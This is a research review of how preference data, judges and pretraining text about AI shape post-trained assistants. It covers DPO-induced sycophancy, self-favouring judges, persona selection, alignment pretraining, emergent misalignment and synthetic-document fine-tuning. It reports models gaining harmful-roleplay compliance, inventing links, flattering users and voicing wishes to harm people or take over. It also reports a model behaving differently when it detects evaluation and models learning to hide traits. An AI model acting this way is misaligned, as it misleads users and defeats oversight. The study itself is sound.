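The researchers also trained 15 models on pairs of answers from different teachers. The log of the ratio between the rate at which the preferred teacher gives in and the rate for the rejected teacher, ln(s_C/s_R), accounted for 76 percent of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half of DPO's increase, so the contrast with the rejected answers mattered more than the content of the preferred ones.

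None of this was visible in individual examples. Only 11 pairs include a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect.

The effect of DPO on sycophancy comes from the source of the preference pairs, which the definition by comparison would assign to d and j, not from the method m. In the official Tülu 3, where GPT-4o had rated answers from many models, the rate of sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues substituted Qwen3 answers to the same prompts, the rate more than doubled. A researcher who had only studied Olmo 3 might conclude that DPO itself makes models sycophantic.

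### Tracing unintended behaviour to individual pairs

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes how to forecast what a preference dataset will teach a model before training. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, runs the preferred and rejected answers through a model and records which internal features are more active for one group than the other. Each feature corresponds roughly to a concept, such as refusal or flattery. Goodfire reports that its forecasts matched what models learned from DPO with an R² of 0.9.

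Most of the case studies used Dolci, Olmo 3's preference data. DPO on it improved general performance but made models more willing to answer harmful requests, especially those framed as fiction. In its own account, the Allen Institute (Ai2, 2026) confirms that Goodfire traced part of this increased willingness to pairs in which the preferred answer complied with the request and the rejected one discouraged it. The size rule could produce such pairs without any judge, because it labeled compliance as better whenever the large model complied and the small one refused.

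The change can be large in one area and barely affect the average. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that DPO raised Olmo 3 7B's compliance with harmful roleplay from 39.3 to 70.0 percent. At the same stage, the average safety score of the 32B Instruct version fell by only 3.2 points.

Goodfire also found behaviours that few people would think to test. After DPO, the models gave more links in answers about sensitive topics, but nearly all the links were invented. The models also praised users for nonsensical theories of physics. They became more likely to write crude fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, because in one group of pairs the preferred answers contained such stories and the rejected ones were refusals.

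To check the method, the researchers planted a trait by rewriting a small part of the training data so that answers mentioned goblins. The trained model then brought up goblins in about half of its responses to unrelated prompts. The method found the trait, and interventions such as filtering and subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the reward largely removed it. Similar interventions restored the safeguards and kept the general improvement, but they only partly reduced the invented links and the flattery about physics.

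Goodfire's tests showed roughly no overall change in sycophancy. This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues, but the two groups trained partly different models, and Blank and colleagues counted only cases where a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Filtering can work when a fault comes from an identifiable group of pairs, but it fails when the fault is spread over the whole dataset. In Goodfire's earlier work on OLMo 2 7B, removing the flagged pairs reduced a harmful behaviour by 63 percent, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78 percent. As with the teacher's answers in SFT, showing the model an alternative worked better than deleting data.

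### Judges that favour their relatives

A judge can also distort the evaluation by favouring its own answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. Each model favoured its own summaries more than the other models did. GPT-4 picked out its own with 73.5 percent accuracy, and models trained to recognize their own text better preferred it more strongly.

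Two judges that each favour their own summaries can't both be right about the same pair, so at least one of them is biased. The result doesn't show how large each model's bias is, because the model that writes better summaries should win more often even with unbiased judges. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this criticism of the early studies in general.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) corrects for it by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The study used four families of open models and 194 prompts, showed each pair of answers in both orders, and collected 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own answers, so any answer from its family came from another model in the same family. The table gives the share of comparisons each family won, counting a split verdict as half a win.

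| Family that wrote the answer | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

The usual measure of bias is how much more a judge favors its own model family than other families. By that measure, Qwen appears to have a bias of 16 points and Yi none, mainly because Qwen wrote better answers. The corrected measure gives both the same bias. Using human verdicts to control for answer quality didn't reduce the bias, though the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs.

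Familiarity may explain much of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. One judge assigned about twice the probability per token to those answers as to others, and accounting for this reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent. The order of the answers was an even bigger problem, since swapping them changed 55.4 percent of verdicts.

### The same judge in training and evaluation

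The two problems combine when one model family helps to train a student and then grades it. We can write a judge's score as Q + bT, where Q is the quality the team wants, T is the amount of some stylistic habit, and b is how strongly the judge rewards that habit. Training on this judge's labels tends to raise both Q and T. If Q rises by 2 points, T by 6, and b is 1, the judge's score rises by 8 points. The score from a second judge with b = 0.2 rises by 3.2. Six of the first judge's 8 points come from the student learning the habit that judge rewards.

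Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this bonus. They trained two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on answers to 30,000 prompts by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. They then compared the resulting students in pairs, with the teachers as judges. For student i the leakage is

(W_own − W_mean) / W_mean

where W_own is its win rate when its own teacher judges, and W_mean is the average of that and its win rate under the other student's teacher. The score for a pair averages the two students. For evenly matched students, a score of 23.6 percent means that each wins about 62 percent of comparisons before its own teacher and 38 percent before the other's.

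That was the score for Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. It fell to 8.9 percent when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8 percent when the judges came from older series. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. The judges couldn't reliably recognize their students' answers, but in a later test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.

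These figures come from SFT, where the judge was also the teacher. To test a judge that only supplies labels, Li and colleagues first trained a model on human-written answers, then trained it with DPO on each judge's rankings. The score was 5.2 percent, equivalent to win rates of about 53 and 47 percent. Sharing a judge therefore seems to matter much less than sharing a teacher, though a gap of this size could still reverse a close comparison between two training methods.

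An unrelated judge reveals the bonus in a crossed design. The team trains one student with labels from judge A and one with labels from judge B, and has both judges score both students. If S_AB is the score of the student trained by A and graded by B, the average bonus is

(S_AA − S_AB − S_BA + S_BB) / 2

A judge's general strictness and a student's general quality both cancel out. With invented scores of 60, 52, 50 and 54, the bonus is 6 points.

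This design can't detect a bias that both judges share. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, which could mean that neither is biased or that both have the same bias. A shared bias is plausible, because Parikh found that 102 models converge on the same brands.

Only a human panel can settle whether a judge is biased towards answers from related models. Li and colleagues used existing human verdicts to check GPT-4 on pairs that included an answer from a related model, such as Vicuna. They compared how often GPT-4 chose the related model's answer when people had preferred the other one with how often it made the opposite mistake. The first rate was 17.8 points higher, and correcting the judge's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3. Even a fairly small panel can reveal a strong bias. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50 percent has a margin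 of error of about 5 points, so the panel could detect the 24-point gap found after SFT but not the 5-point gap after DPO.

### Costs and remaining biases

Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for Tülu 3 cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts, or 4 cents per prompt. Paying people $15 an hour to make one comparison per prompt would cost about $136,000 if each comparison took two minutes.

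| Source of labels | Cost | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | Highest, about 50 cents per comparison on the assumptions above | People may mistake a confident manner for ability, and some may consult a chatbot |
| Unrelated judge model | A few cents per prompt | Tastes common to many assistants, and sensitivity to the order of answers |
| Program check | Writing the program, then almost nothing | Ignores whatever it can't check, and can strengthen habits the model already has |
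| The base model's own judgments | One or more extra passes over each answer | Favours text it finds familiar, including any assistant text from pretraining |

High agreement with people isn't enough reason to choose a judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that judge models have different preferences, and warns that a single agreement figure can hide these differences. For instance, one of the four judges it compared had no preference for longer answers. For a team studying answer length, that should matter more than a few points of overall agreement.

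For a study of whether a method can create a trait, the safest labels come from program checks where the task allows them, and from people where it doesn't. Using the base model's own judgments keeps other assistants out of the labeling, but assistant text in its pretraining data can still influence those judgments. A team comparing two methods for practical use can train both with the same cheap judge, as long as it evaluates them with an unrelated judge and spends its human-labeling budget on a random sample of the final comparisons.

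## Interpreting alignment experiments on models that already know about AI assistants

Many alignment experiments train a model on a few examples of good or bad behaviour and measure how far the behaviour spreads. The results are hard to interpret when the model has already been trained on text about AI assistants. If the model behaves honestly in situations the examples didn't cover, it may have generalized from the examples, or the examples may have matched a character it had already learned.

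### Teaching values or selecting a character

Marks and colleagues think that models normally match a character they already know. According to their persona selection model, post-training refines the Assistant, one of the characters learned in pretraining, and the Assistant's traits then largely explain how the post-trained model behaves.

This gives a rule for predicting the effect of a training example. For a prompt x and an answer y, ask what sort of character would answer x with y. Training on the pair makes the Assistant more like that character. In its strictest form, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, fine-tuning works like Bayesian updating. For a chatbot C and some other character H,

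log [P(C | data) / P(H | data)] = log [P(C) / P(H)] + Σ log [P(yᵢ | xᵢ, C) / P(yᵢ | xᵢ, H)]

The first term on the right comes from pretraining, and each training example adds one term to the sum. Suppose a base model trained on recent web text starts with odds of 1 to 100 for the chatbot, and a model that has read very little about chatbots starts with 1 to a billion. If each example is ten times more likely to come from a chatbot than from the other character, the first model needs four examples to reach 100 to 1 in the chatbot's favour, and the second needs eleven. A model that has never read about chatbots has no chatbot character to select, so training has to build the behaviour from characters the model has read about, such as clerks and librarians.

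A model that adopts a character from its pretraining text also adopts that character's other traits. Suppose a team trains a recent base model on a few hundred polite refusals, and the model afterwards also hedges its medical advice and denies having feelings. The examples may only have determined which character the model plays, with the values coming from the pretraining text, so this result alone doesn't show that good values generalize from little data. A team can check for this by measuring traits that the examples don't show. Denying feelings as an AI is much better evidence that the model is playing a chatbot than politeness is, because helpful people are polite too.

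Marks and colleagues give an example of a trait that almost certainly came from stories about AI. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its reasoning for it, a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover that post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded. They also say information about earlier chatbots appears to influence the characters current assistants play.

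Training against such an inherited character may only hide it. Suppose a base model sometimes responds as Sydney, the hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, and its developers penalize every mention of Sydney. The model may learn to avoid the subject while keeping its knowledge of Sydney, and later models may learn from its transcripts that assistants conceal such characters. Training the model to acknowledge Sydney and explain how the two differ might work better. The evidence for this chain of events is anecdotal, but experimenters should take the first step seriously, because a model that stops showing a trait in its answers may have only learned to hide it.

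Marks and colleagues don't know how completely persona selection explains an assistant's behaviour. In one of their tests, the user promises to flip a coin to choose between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the model continues the user's message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave an 88 percent probability to the coin landing on the side for the harmless task and 1 percent to the other side. Across many variants of the test, its base model typically gave each side about 50 percent. Post-training had therefore changed what the model predicts even when the Assistant isn't speaking, so it did more than refine the Assistant character. They also cite small models that seemed to learn chess puzzles from scratch in fine-tuning. Persona selection is therefore most plausible as an explanation when the training is short and the behaviour is common in the pretraining text.

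### Changing what the base model has read about AI

If an assistant's character comes from pretraining, changing the pretraining text about AI should change that character. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion of midtraining data. One variant was trained on the natural amount of text about AI, and a second on data with most of that text filtered out. Two more were trained on the natural text plus invented documents, which made up about 1 percent of all tokens and showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems choose well in one variant's documents and badly in the other's. Training one model from start to finish took about 20,000 GPU-hours and cost about $35,000.

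The test has 4,174 questions, all written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each describes a situation and offers the AI an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or its own. For 2,671 questions, based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, the researchers generated roughly 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents per question. They wrote no documents for the other 1,503 questions, which are based on a textbook.

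The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the article questions, before and after SFT and DPO. The last three columns differ only in the system prompt.

| Text about AI | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Natural, plus misaligned documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
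| Natural, plus aligned documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Filtered, plus aligned documents | 4.2% | 15.6% | 10.6% | 7.3% |

Adding aligned documents cut the base model's misaligned choices on the article questions from 45 to 9 percent. On the textbook questions, the rate fell from 40 to 6 percent, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Filtering had a smaller effect, lowering the rates to 31 percent on the article questions and 22 percent on the textbook ones.

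The filtering result is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers presented each question with its two options in both orders, so a model with no preference, or one that always picks the first option, chooses the misaligned answer 50 percent of the time. The unfiltered model chose it 45 percent of the time, so it only slightly preferred the aligned answer. It also had the strongest bias towards one position, which pulls a score towards 50 percent regardless of what the model has read about AI. The unfiltered model's pretraining came from an earlier project, and each variant is a single run. Ordinary text about AI may well make models less aligned, but some of the 14-point gap could have other causes.

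The invented documents can clearly produce a preference for bad behaviour, though, if they come late in training. When the researchers added misaligned documents only during midtraining, the base model chose the misaligned action 67 percent of the time. When they added the documents in an extra billion tokens of training after midtraining, the rate was 74 percent.

It is less clear that the aligned documents created a better character. The researchers also tried two sets of stories about admirable characters, one of them classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion. Both worked much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas. If any good example could improve the Assistant, the stories should have helped more. The researchers suggest that the stories contain too little about AI per page, or that the dilemma documents resemble the test. On a separate personality test, the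 aligned documents reduced some dark traits in the base model, but post-training removed most of the differences between variants.

Existing assistants, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the invented documents, so the model with aligned documents was trained on about 5.5 billion more tokens of assistant prose than the unfiltered model. The model with misaligned documents is a better control because it was trained on the same amount of assistant prose. After post-training, the aligned model's advantage was 12 to 14 points over this control, depending on the system prompt, and 22 to 29 points over the unfiltered model. Between a third and a half of the advantage over the unfiltered model also appeared in the model with misaligned documents, so that part can't come from descriptions of good behaviour.

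### The same assistant data for every variant

After pretraining, all the variants trained on the same Dolci-Instruct conversations, much of which GPT models and QwQ-32B had written. The filtered model was pretrained without any web page that named OpenAI or mentioned large language models. But during SFT it trained on the whole Dolci-Instruct dataset twice, about 4 billion tokens in all, with an assistant in every conversation. It therefore learned a good deal about how an assistant writes, even if it had trained on little text about AI.

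This limits what the results after post-training can show about filtering. Without a system prompt, the gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank from 14 points to 4, but it was still 10 points when the prompt mentioned an AI assistant. Part of the effect of filtering may have vanished because both models learned the same assistant from Dolci, or because any long training run might weaken what a model learned earlier.

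Another experiment in the paper makes the second explanation less likely. The researchers fine-tuned the finished models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises, and the rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. That run was much shorter than SFT, so the evidence is modest. Post-training the filtered model on answers written by people would test the explanation more directly.

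Surprisingly, the model that read the misaligned documents throughout pretraining ended up better than the unfiltered model under every system prompt. The researchers think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Models that read the documents only late in training still chose the misaligned action about 45 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 35 percent for the unfiltered model. Marks and colleagues' summary, that more text about bad AI leads to a worse assistant, is therefore true only of late exposure.

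The Dolci safety data also covers different risks from the test. It mostly trains a model to refuse harmful requests from users, while the test covers deception and power-seeking. The researchers attribute the slight rise in the aligned model's rate after post-training, from 9 to 13 percent, to this mismatch. Since the post-training data hardly addressed deception or power-seeking, the result doesn't show that alignment is better taught in pretraining than in post-training.

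### A larger model after reinforcement learning

*Alignment Pretraining* stopped at DPO. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, added reinforcement learning and more realistic tests. It started with an ordinarily pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 of the aligned documents (about 340 million tokens), another on as many misaligned ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

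On the multiple-choice questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order. The differences between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three chose the aligned action more often.

On five of seven conversational tests, the models with aligned and misaligned documents got similar scores. The model with aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one with misaligned documents did better on a set of difficult moral trade-offs. Both scored at least as well as the model without documents on all seven tests. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores didn't differ significantly.

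OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment more salient to the model. The documents might also make the model better at recognizing a test, but OpenAI did not check this. Because the misaligned documents also improved the model's behavior in conversation, a team that had compared only the aligned documents with no documents could have wrongly attributed the improvement to descriptions of good AI.

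The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the effect shrank. OpenAI used a stronger model, fewer tokens of documents and reinforcement learning. The amount of text alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because about 500 million tokens of aligned documents at the end of training reduced the smaller model's misaligned choices to 15 percent after SFT and DPO. OpenAI's base model was also trained on ordinary web text, including any about chatbots, and OpenAI doesn't say who wrote its SFT examples. If a model has already learned a firm idea of an assistant from other sources, training it on more documents may change it little. That would fit persona selection, but the results also fit the simpler explanation that the documents only taught the models how to answer questions like those in the test.

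### Emergent misalignment

Many alignment experiments start from a finished chat model. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained chat models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary programming requests. After this training, the models' answers also included wishes to harm people or take over the world, which had nothing to do with programming.

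Marks and colleagues explain this as persona selection. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, so the training makes the Assistant more like such a person. When the user in the training examples asks for insecure code, the same code is only evidence of following instructions, and the broad misbehaviour doesn't appear. This difference is good evidence against the simplest alternative, that any training on bad code damages the model's earlier safety training.

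Researchers also found a feature inside GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. The misaligned behavior seems to draw on what the model learned about such characters during pretraining.

A rival explanation is that emergent misalignment depends on the model's knowledge of existing assistants. On this view, a current model has been trained on so many chatbot conversations that it assigns almost no probability to a normal chatbot writing insecure code unasked. Fine-tuning it to write such code is therefore strong evidence that it is not playing a normal chatbot. Dropping the chatbot role altogether would be a large change after so much post-training, so the model makes a smaller one and plays the evil version of ChatGPT that people produce with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety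 training. Someone who believes that the helpful persona is a thin layer added in post-training would instead expect the model to misbehave because it has unlearned something pretraining never taught it.

To support the rival explanation, one of its proponents gave questions from the emergent misalignment tests to DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which has had no post-training. When asked in a chat format how to make a quick buck, the model listed freelancing, selling unwanted items and paid surveys. In a second test, the prompt was a fragment of Python code that appeared to call GPT-4o-mini and offer it one wish. The model completed it with a wish for peace. When the code called Claude 3.5 Haiku instead, the model answered that an AI language model has no personal wishes.

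These samples show that the base model can write as a harmless chatbot, and even vary the answer with the chatbot's name. They also show that testing a model with bare questions can be misleading, since Liu and colleagues had called the earlier DeepSeek-V3-Base "nearly pure" because it seldom answered them. But the samples are informal, and the proponent chose each from between two and ten candidates. Among roughly 30 responses, one had the chatbot wishing to kill the president and another included a code comment about destroying humans. More importantly, the samples show only that the model knows what a normal assistant is like. The rival explanation requires that knowledge, but persona selection is also compatible with it. The proponent conceded that two opposite stories had both seemed plausible, and added a third, that the model might be imitating the alarming transcripts people post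 from such experiments.

If that is right, measurements will change as papers about emergent misalignment enter the pretraining data. A later base model could recognize the set-up and produce the behaviour the papers describe. Researchers might then report that emergent misalignment grows with capability, when the cause was more text about it in the newer model's pretraining data.

The explanations make different predictions for models that haven't been through ordinary post-training.

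| Explanation | Recent base model, no post-training | Vintage model, post-trained on people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning undoes post-training | No broad change, since there is nothing to undo | Broad misbehaviour |
| The examples select a bad character | Broad misbehaviour | Broad misbehaviour, in the manner of human villains |
| The model reacts against a known assistant | Broad misbehaviour, like a jailbroken chatbot's | A weaker effect, since pretraining supplied no chatbots or jailbreaks |

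A run from a recent base model can therefore separate the first explanation from the other two, but not those two from each other, because the base model still knows about assistants. The base model also needs testing before the run, because a few of its answers may already be alarming.

*Alignment Pretraining* comes close to the missing experiment. It fine-tuned all four main variants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and advice about extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and judged the results. Every variant became broadly misaligned on every dataset, and none was consistently more resistant than the others.

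The filtered model had read little about AI in pretraining, but it had already learned an assistant's manner from Dolci during SFT and DPO, before the fine-tuning started. The result therefore doesn't refute the idea that the model was reacting against an assistant it already knew. It does show that neither filtering nor better results on the multiple-choice test protect a model that has been through ordinary post-training. Fine-tuning the filtered base model directly would test this explanation better, and using a vintage model would be better still.

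### Invented documents in finished chat models

Researchers also use invented documents to give a model false beliefs, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to play Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of German answers. In another study, Llama Nemotron was trained on documents claiming that it adds type hints to Python code only during evaluations. It then began adding them when it could tell that it was being evaluated.

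Studies of this kind usually add the documents to a finished chat model. This poorly imitates what would happen if the same documents were on the web when pretraining began. A finished model already plays a particular assistant, and it learns something new about that character from the documents. In real training, the model would see the documents first and millions of assistant conversations afterward.

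Whether the documents come before or after post-training can make a large difference. When *Alignment Pretraining* added aligned documents at the very end of base training, the model chose the misaligned action 0.9 percent of the time. After SFT and DPO, it did so 15.2 percent of the time. For misaligned documents added at the same point, post-training lowered the rate from 73.5 to 45.7 percent. Post-training brought the two models' rates closer together, so an experiment that ends with the documents may well overstate their lasting effect.

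A more realistic method is to continue pretraining a base model on the documents, mixed with ordinary text, and then post-train it. Researchers often avoid this because it takes more work and few outsiders can reproduce a company's post-training. A fully open project such as Olmo removes the second obstacle, since a team can apply the released recipe with and without the documents. A small model needs a moderate amount of compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the late documents took one billion tokens of extra training, and DPO took five hours on six GPUs. Running both methods once on the same documents would be worthwhile, because if the results agree, the easier method is good enough.

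Short, narrow training also leaves marks that ordinary post-training doesn't. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 specially trained models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had emergent misalignment, six had learned to hide a word in a guessing game, and one had acquired a love of cats from number sequences. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens:

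δⱼ = mean(h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

The researchers chose the web texts without regard to any connection with the training. Yet when they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests, its answers resembled the training data. The model trained on numbers, for example, wrote about cats when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The researchers then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent identified the general aim of the training for 91 percent of the models after asking each one five questions. An agent without the activation results did so for 39 percent, even with 50 questions. In tests with five sets of false facts in two models, comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model instead of the chat model made no significant difference. The trace of a short fine-tuning run was still clear when the comparison also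 included all of the chat training. Broad chat training by itself left little or no such trace.

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by favouring baking in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the original model's values. This made all three models they tried worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary web text. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much in training that any such replacement disrupted it.

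Mixing ordinary web text into the training data is a simple way to weaken the traces. One web text for every ten training documents weakened them considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the topic. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

These results show that a chat model given a short, uniform fine-tuning run is a poor stand-in for one that acquired the same trait during broad post-training, but they don't show that emergent misalignment is an artifact of narrow training. A team that wants to generalize from the first kind of model to the second should mix in unrelated data and check that the effect survives. The starting model still isn't clean, because mixing in data doesn't remove the assistant persona it already learned.

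### Alignment without good characters to copy

If post-training mostly selects a good character, experiments on current models may provide little evidence about whether a method can create good behaviour where none existed. The forum essay *Taking the Training Wheels Off* argues that this matters for AI that is more capable than any human. Nobody has written about how Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, would use superhuman powers, and he might use them badly. Researchers should therefore find out whether they can align a capable language model that has no good characters to copy.

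According to the essay, such an experiment would be hard to design. Removing every moral text from pretraining wouldn't be enough, because the remaining data would still include textbooks written by helpful people and code written by good programmers. Researchers might instead remove one virtue and try to restore it without knowing what is missing, but the essay gives no example of a virtue that is self-contained and easy to find in text. Its other proposal is "Pessimal Pretraining", training on as much misaligned data as possible and seeing how far post-training can repair the result.

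*Alignment Pretraining* contains a small version of that last experiment. A standard post-training recipe partly repaired the model whose base training ended with misaligned documents. But its base training also included hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, and the post-training data came from well-behaved assistants, so the recipe supplied the good character that the experiment is supposed to leave out.

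One reader of the essay argued that a model should extend Atticus Finch's values and way of reasoning, as he might if he were far more intelligent, rather than copy his particular actions. The essayist replied that a model trained on 30 preschool children might learn the values of the kindest child, but those children's lives are too limited to show what kindness requires of an adult. More convincing evidence would be a model that knew only the values of *Beowulf* and worked out for itself that animals' welfare matters.

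Another reader thought the answer depends on whether goodness is a natural category that different minds would all discover. If it is, good human characters may point towards it even where they fall short. The author replied that we can't settle this by studying current models, because they learned human moral categories from human text. Base models that already know about assistants present the same problem, because a model's agreement with its trainers is uninformative when it could have read the answer.

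The most practical objection was that current training methods produce characters almost automatically, so if those methods lead to superhuman AI within a few years, nobody will have time to develop and test an alternative. The author accepted that this might be true but still considered the question neglected. The objection is weaker for research on post-training, where a model without suitable characters is useful as a control even if nobody would deploy it.

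One reader tried a simple version of the experiment with Talkie, a vintage model with no knowledge of moral change since 1930. When asked neutrally about homosexuality, it recommended mental asylums over prisons. When asked in favourable terms, it called homosexuality a harmless vice but still opposed letting gay men serve in the army. The reader suspected that a small model without moral training goes along with the slant of the question, and the essay's author agreed that the answers are little evidence of its values. An experiment on such a model would have to show that it keeps its new views when questions are slanted against them, and that it extends those views to subjects the training didn't mention.

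## Building a post-training pipeline without assistant models

Many results so far are ambiguous because nobody has repeated the experiment on a model free of assistant input. Building such a model requires choosing a starting model, a source of examples, and a source of labels or rewards (b\*, d\* and j\* in the definition by comparison). As of October 2026, no published pipeline is demonstrably clean in all three. The closest attempts use vintage models. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) is the most useful account because it reports where the pipeline relied on modern assistants.

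### Choosing a starting model

The cheapest option is to download a model whose developers collected its training text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The main candidates are BLOOM (from the research collaboration BigScience), LLaMA 1 (from Meta) and Pythia (from the non-profit EleutherAI). Vintage models have much earlier cutoffs. Talkie's training text ends in 1930. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on text from 1700 to 1913. A team in Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with five cutoffs.

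| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Text ends | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Up to 176 billion | 366 billion | Before ChatGPT | Open, with limits on use |
| LLaMA 1 | Up to 65 billion | Up to 1.4 trillion | Before ChatGPT | Research only, on application |
| Pythia | Up to 12 billion | 300 billion | 2020 | Apache 2.0, a permissive licence |
| Talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | 1930 | Apache 2.0 |
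| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 140 billion (54 billion, repeated) | 1913 | Open |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | Open release planned |

According to a summary on daily.dev, the Zurich team plans to publish Ranke-4B's data, checkpoints and code, with some control over access to sensitive material.

BLOOM is the largest of these models but probably not the most capable, because it was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter, compared with about 22 for the largest LLaMA 1. Updating all 176 billion parameters with the usual optimizer takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 2.8 terabytes in total, which would fill 36 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, so most teams would use BLOOM's 7-billion-parameter version. LLaMA 1 is the better choice for a study that needs a more capable model, if the team can get permission to use it. Pythia is the easiest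 to audit, because EleutherAI documented its corpus and published intermediate checkpoints.

None of the three is free of the idea of an AI assistant, because their training text includes science fiction and research on dialogue systems. Pythia 12B refused every harmful request once the prompt described a helpful AI assistant. The three are suitable for studying what text from modern chatbots adds, but a team needs a vintage model to test whether post-training can create an assistant from nothing.

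A team with more money can train a new model on modern text. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out pages about AI, at about $35,000 per model, but a topic filter keeps pages that chatbots wrote about other subjects. Selecting by date is more reliable. Common Crawl records when it fetched each page, so a snapshot from before November 2022 can't contain ChatGPT's answers.

Finance researchers have already built models this way, to test forecasts on models that can't know the outcome. Luo and colleagues describe several families with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, about 100 billion training tokens per year and at most 4 billion parameters. If a team gave the same post-training to the models for 2018, 2021 and 2024 and measured a trait Y, it could estimate the effect of the chatbot years as

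E = (Y_2024 − Y_2021) − (Y_2021 − Y_2018)

The second bracket estimates how much the trait changes in three ordinary years. With invented refusal rates of 12, 15 and 40 percent, E is 22 percentage points. Much else changed after 2021, and the team would have to check whether a modern model had filtered any of the text. Still, these models differ far less from one another than a vintage model does from a current one.

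#### Ability and cost of vintage models

Luo and colleagues tested several base models on ARC-Easy, which asks school science questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. Random guessing scores about 25 percent on either. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite part of HellaSwag in older prose. GPT-1900 is a vintage model trained on text from before 1900.

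| Base model | Parameters | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | HellaSwag in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 36.7% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% | 54.0% |

On the standard tests, GPT-2 XL nearly matches Talkie with an eighth of the parameters. When the tests are written in older prose, Talkie comes close to Qwen3, so part of the vintage models' deficit comes from the language of the test. The gap is still large on science questions and worse on code. Levine and colleagues gave vintage models example Python programs and 100 attempts per problem, and the only correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example.

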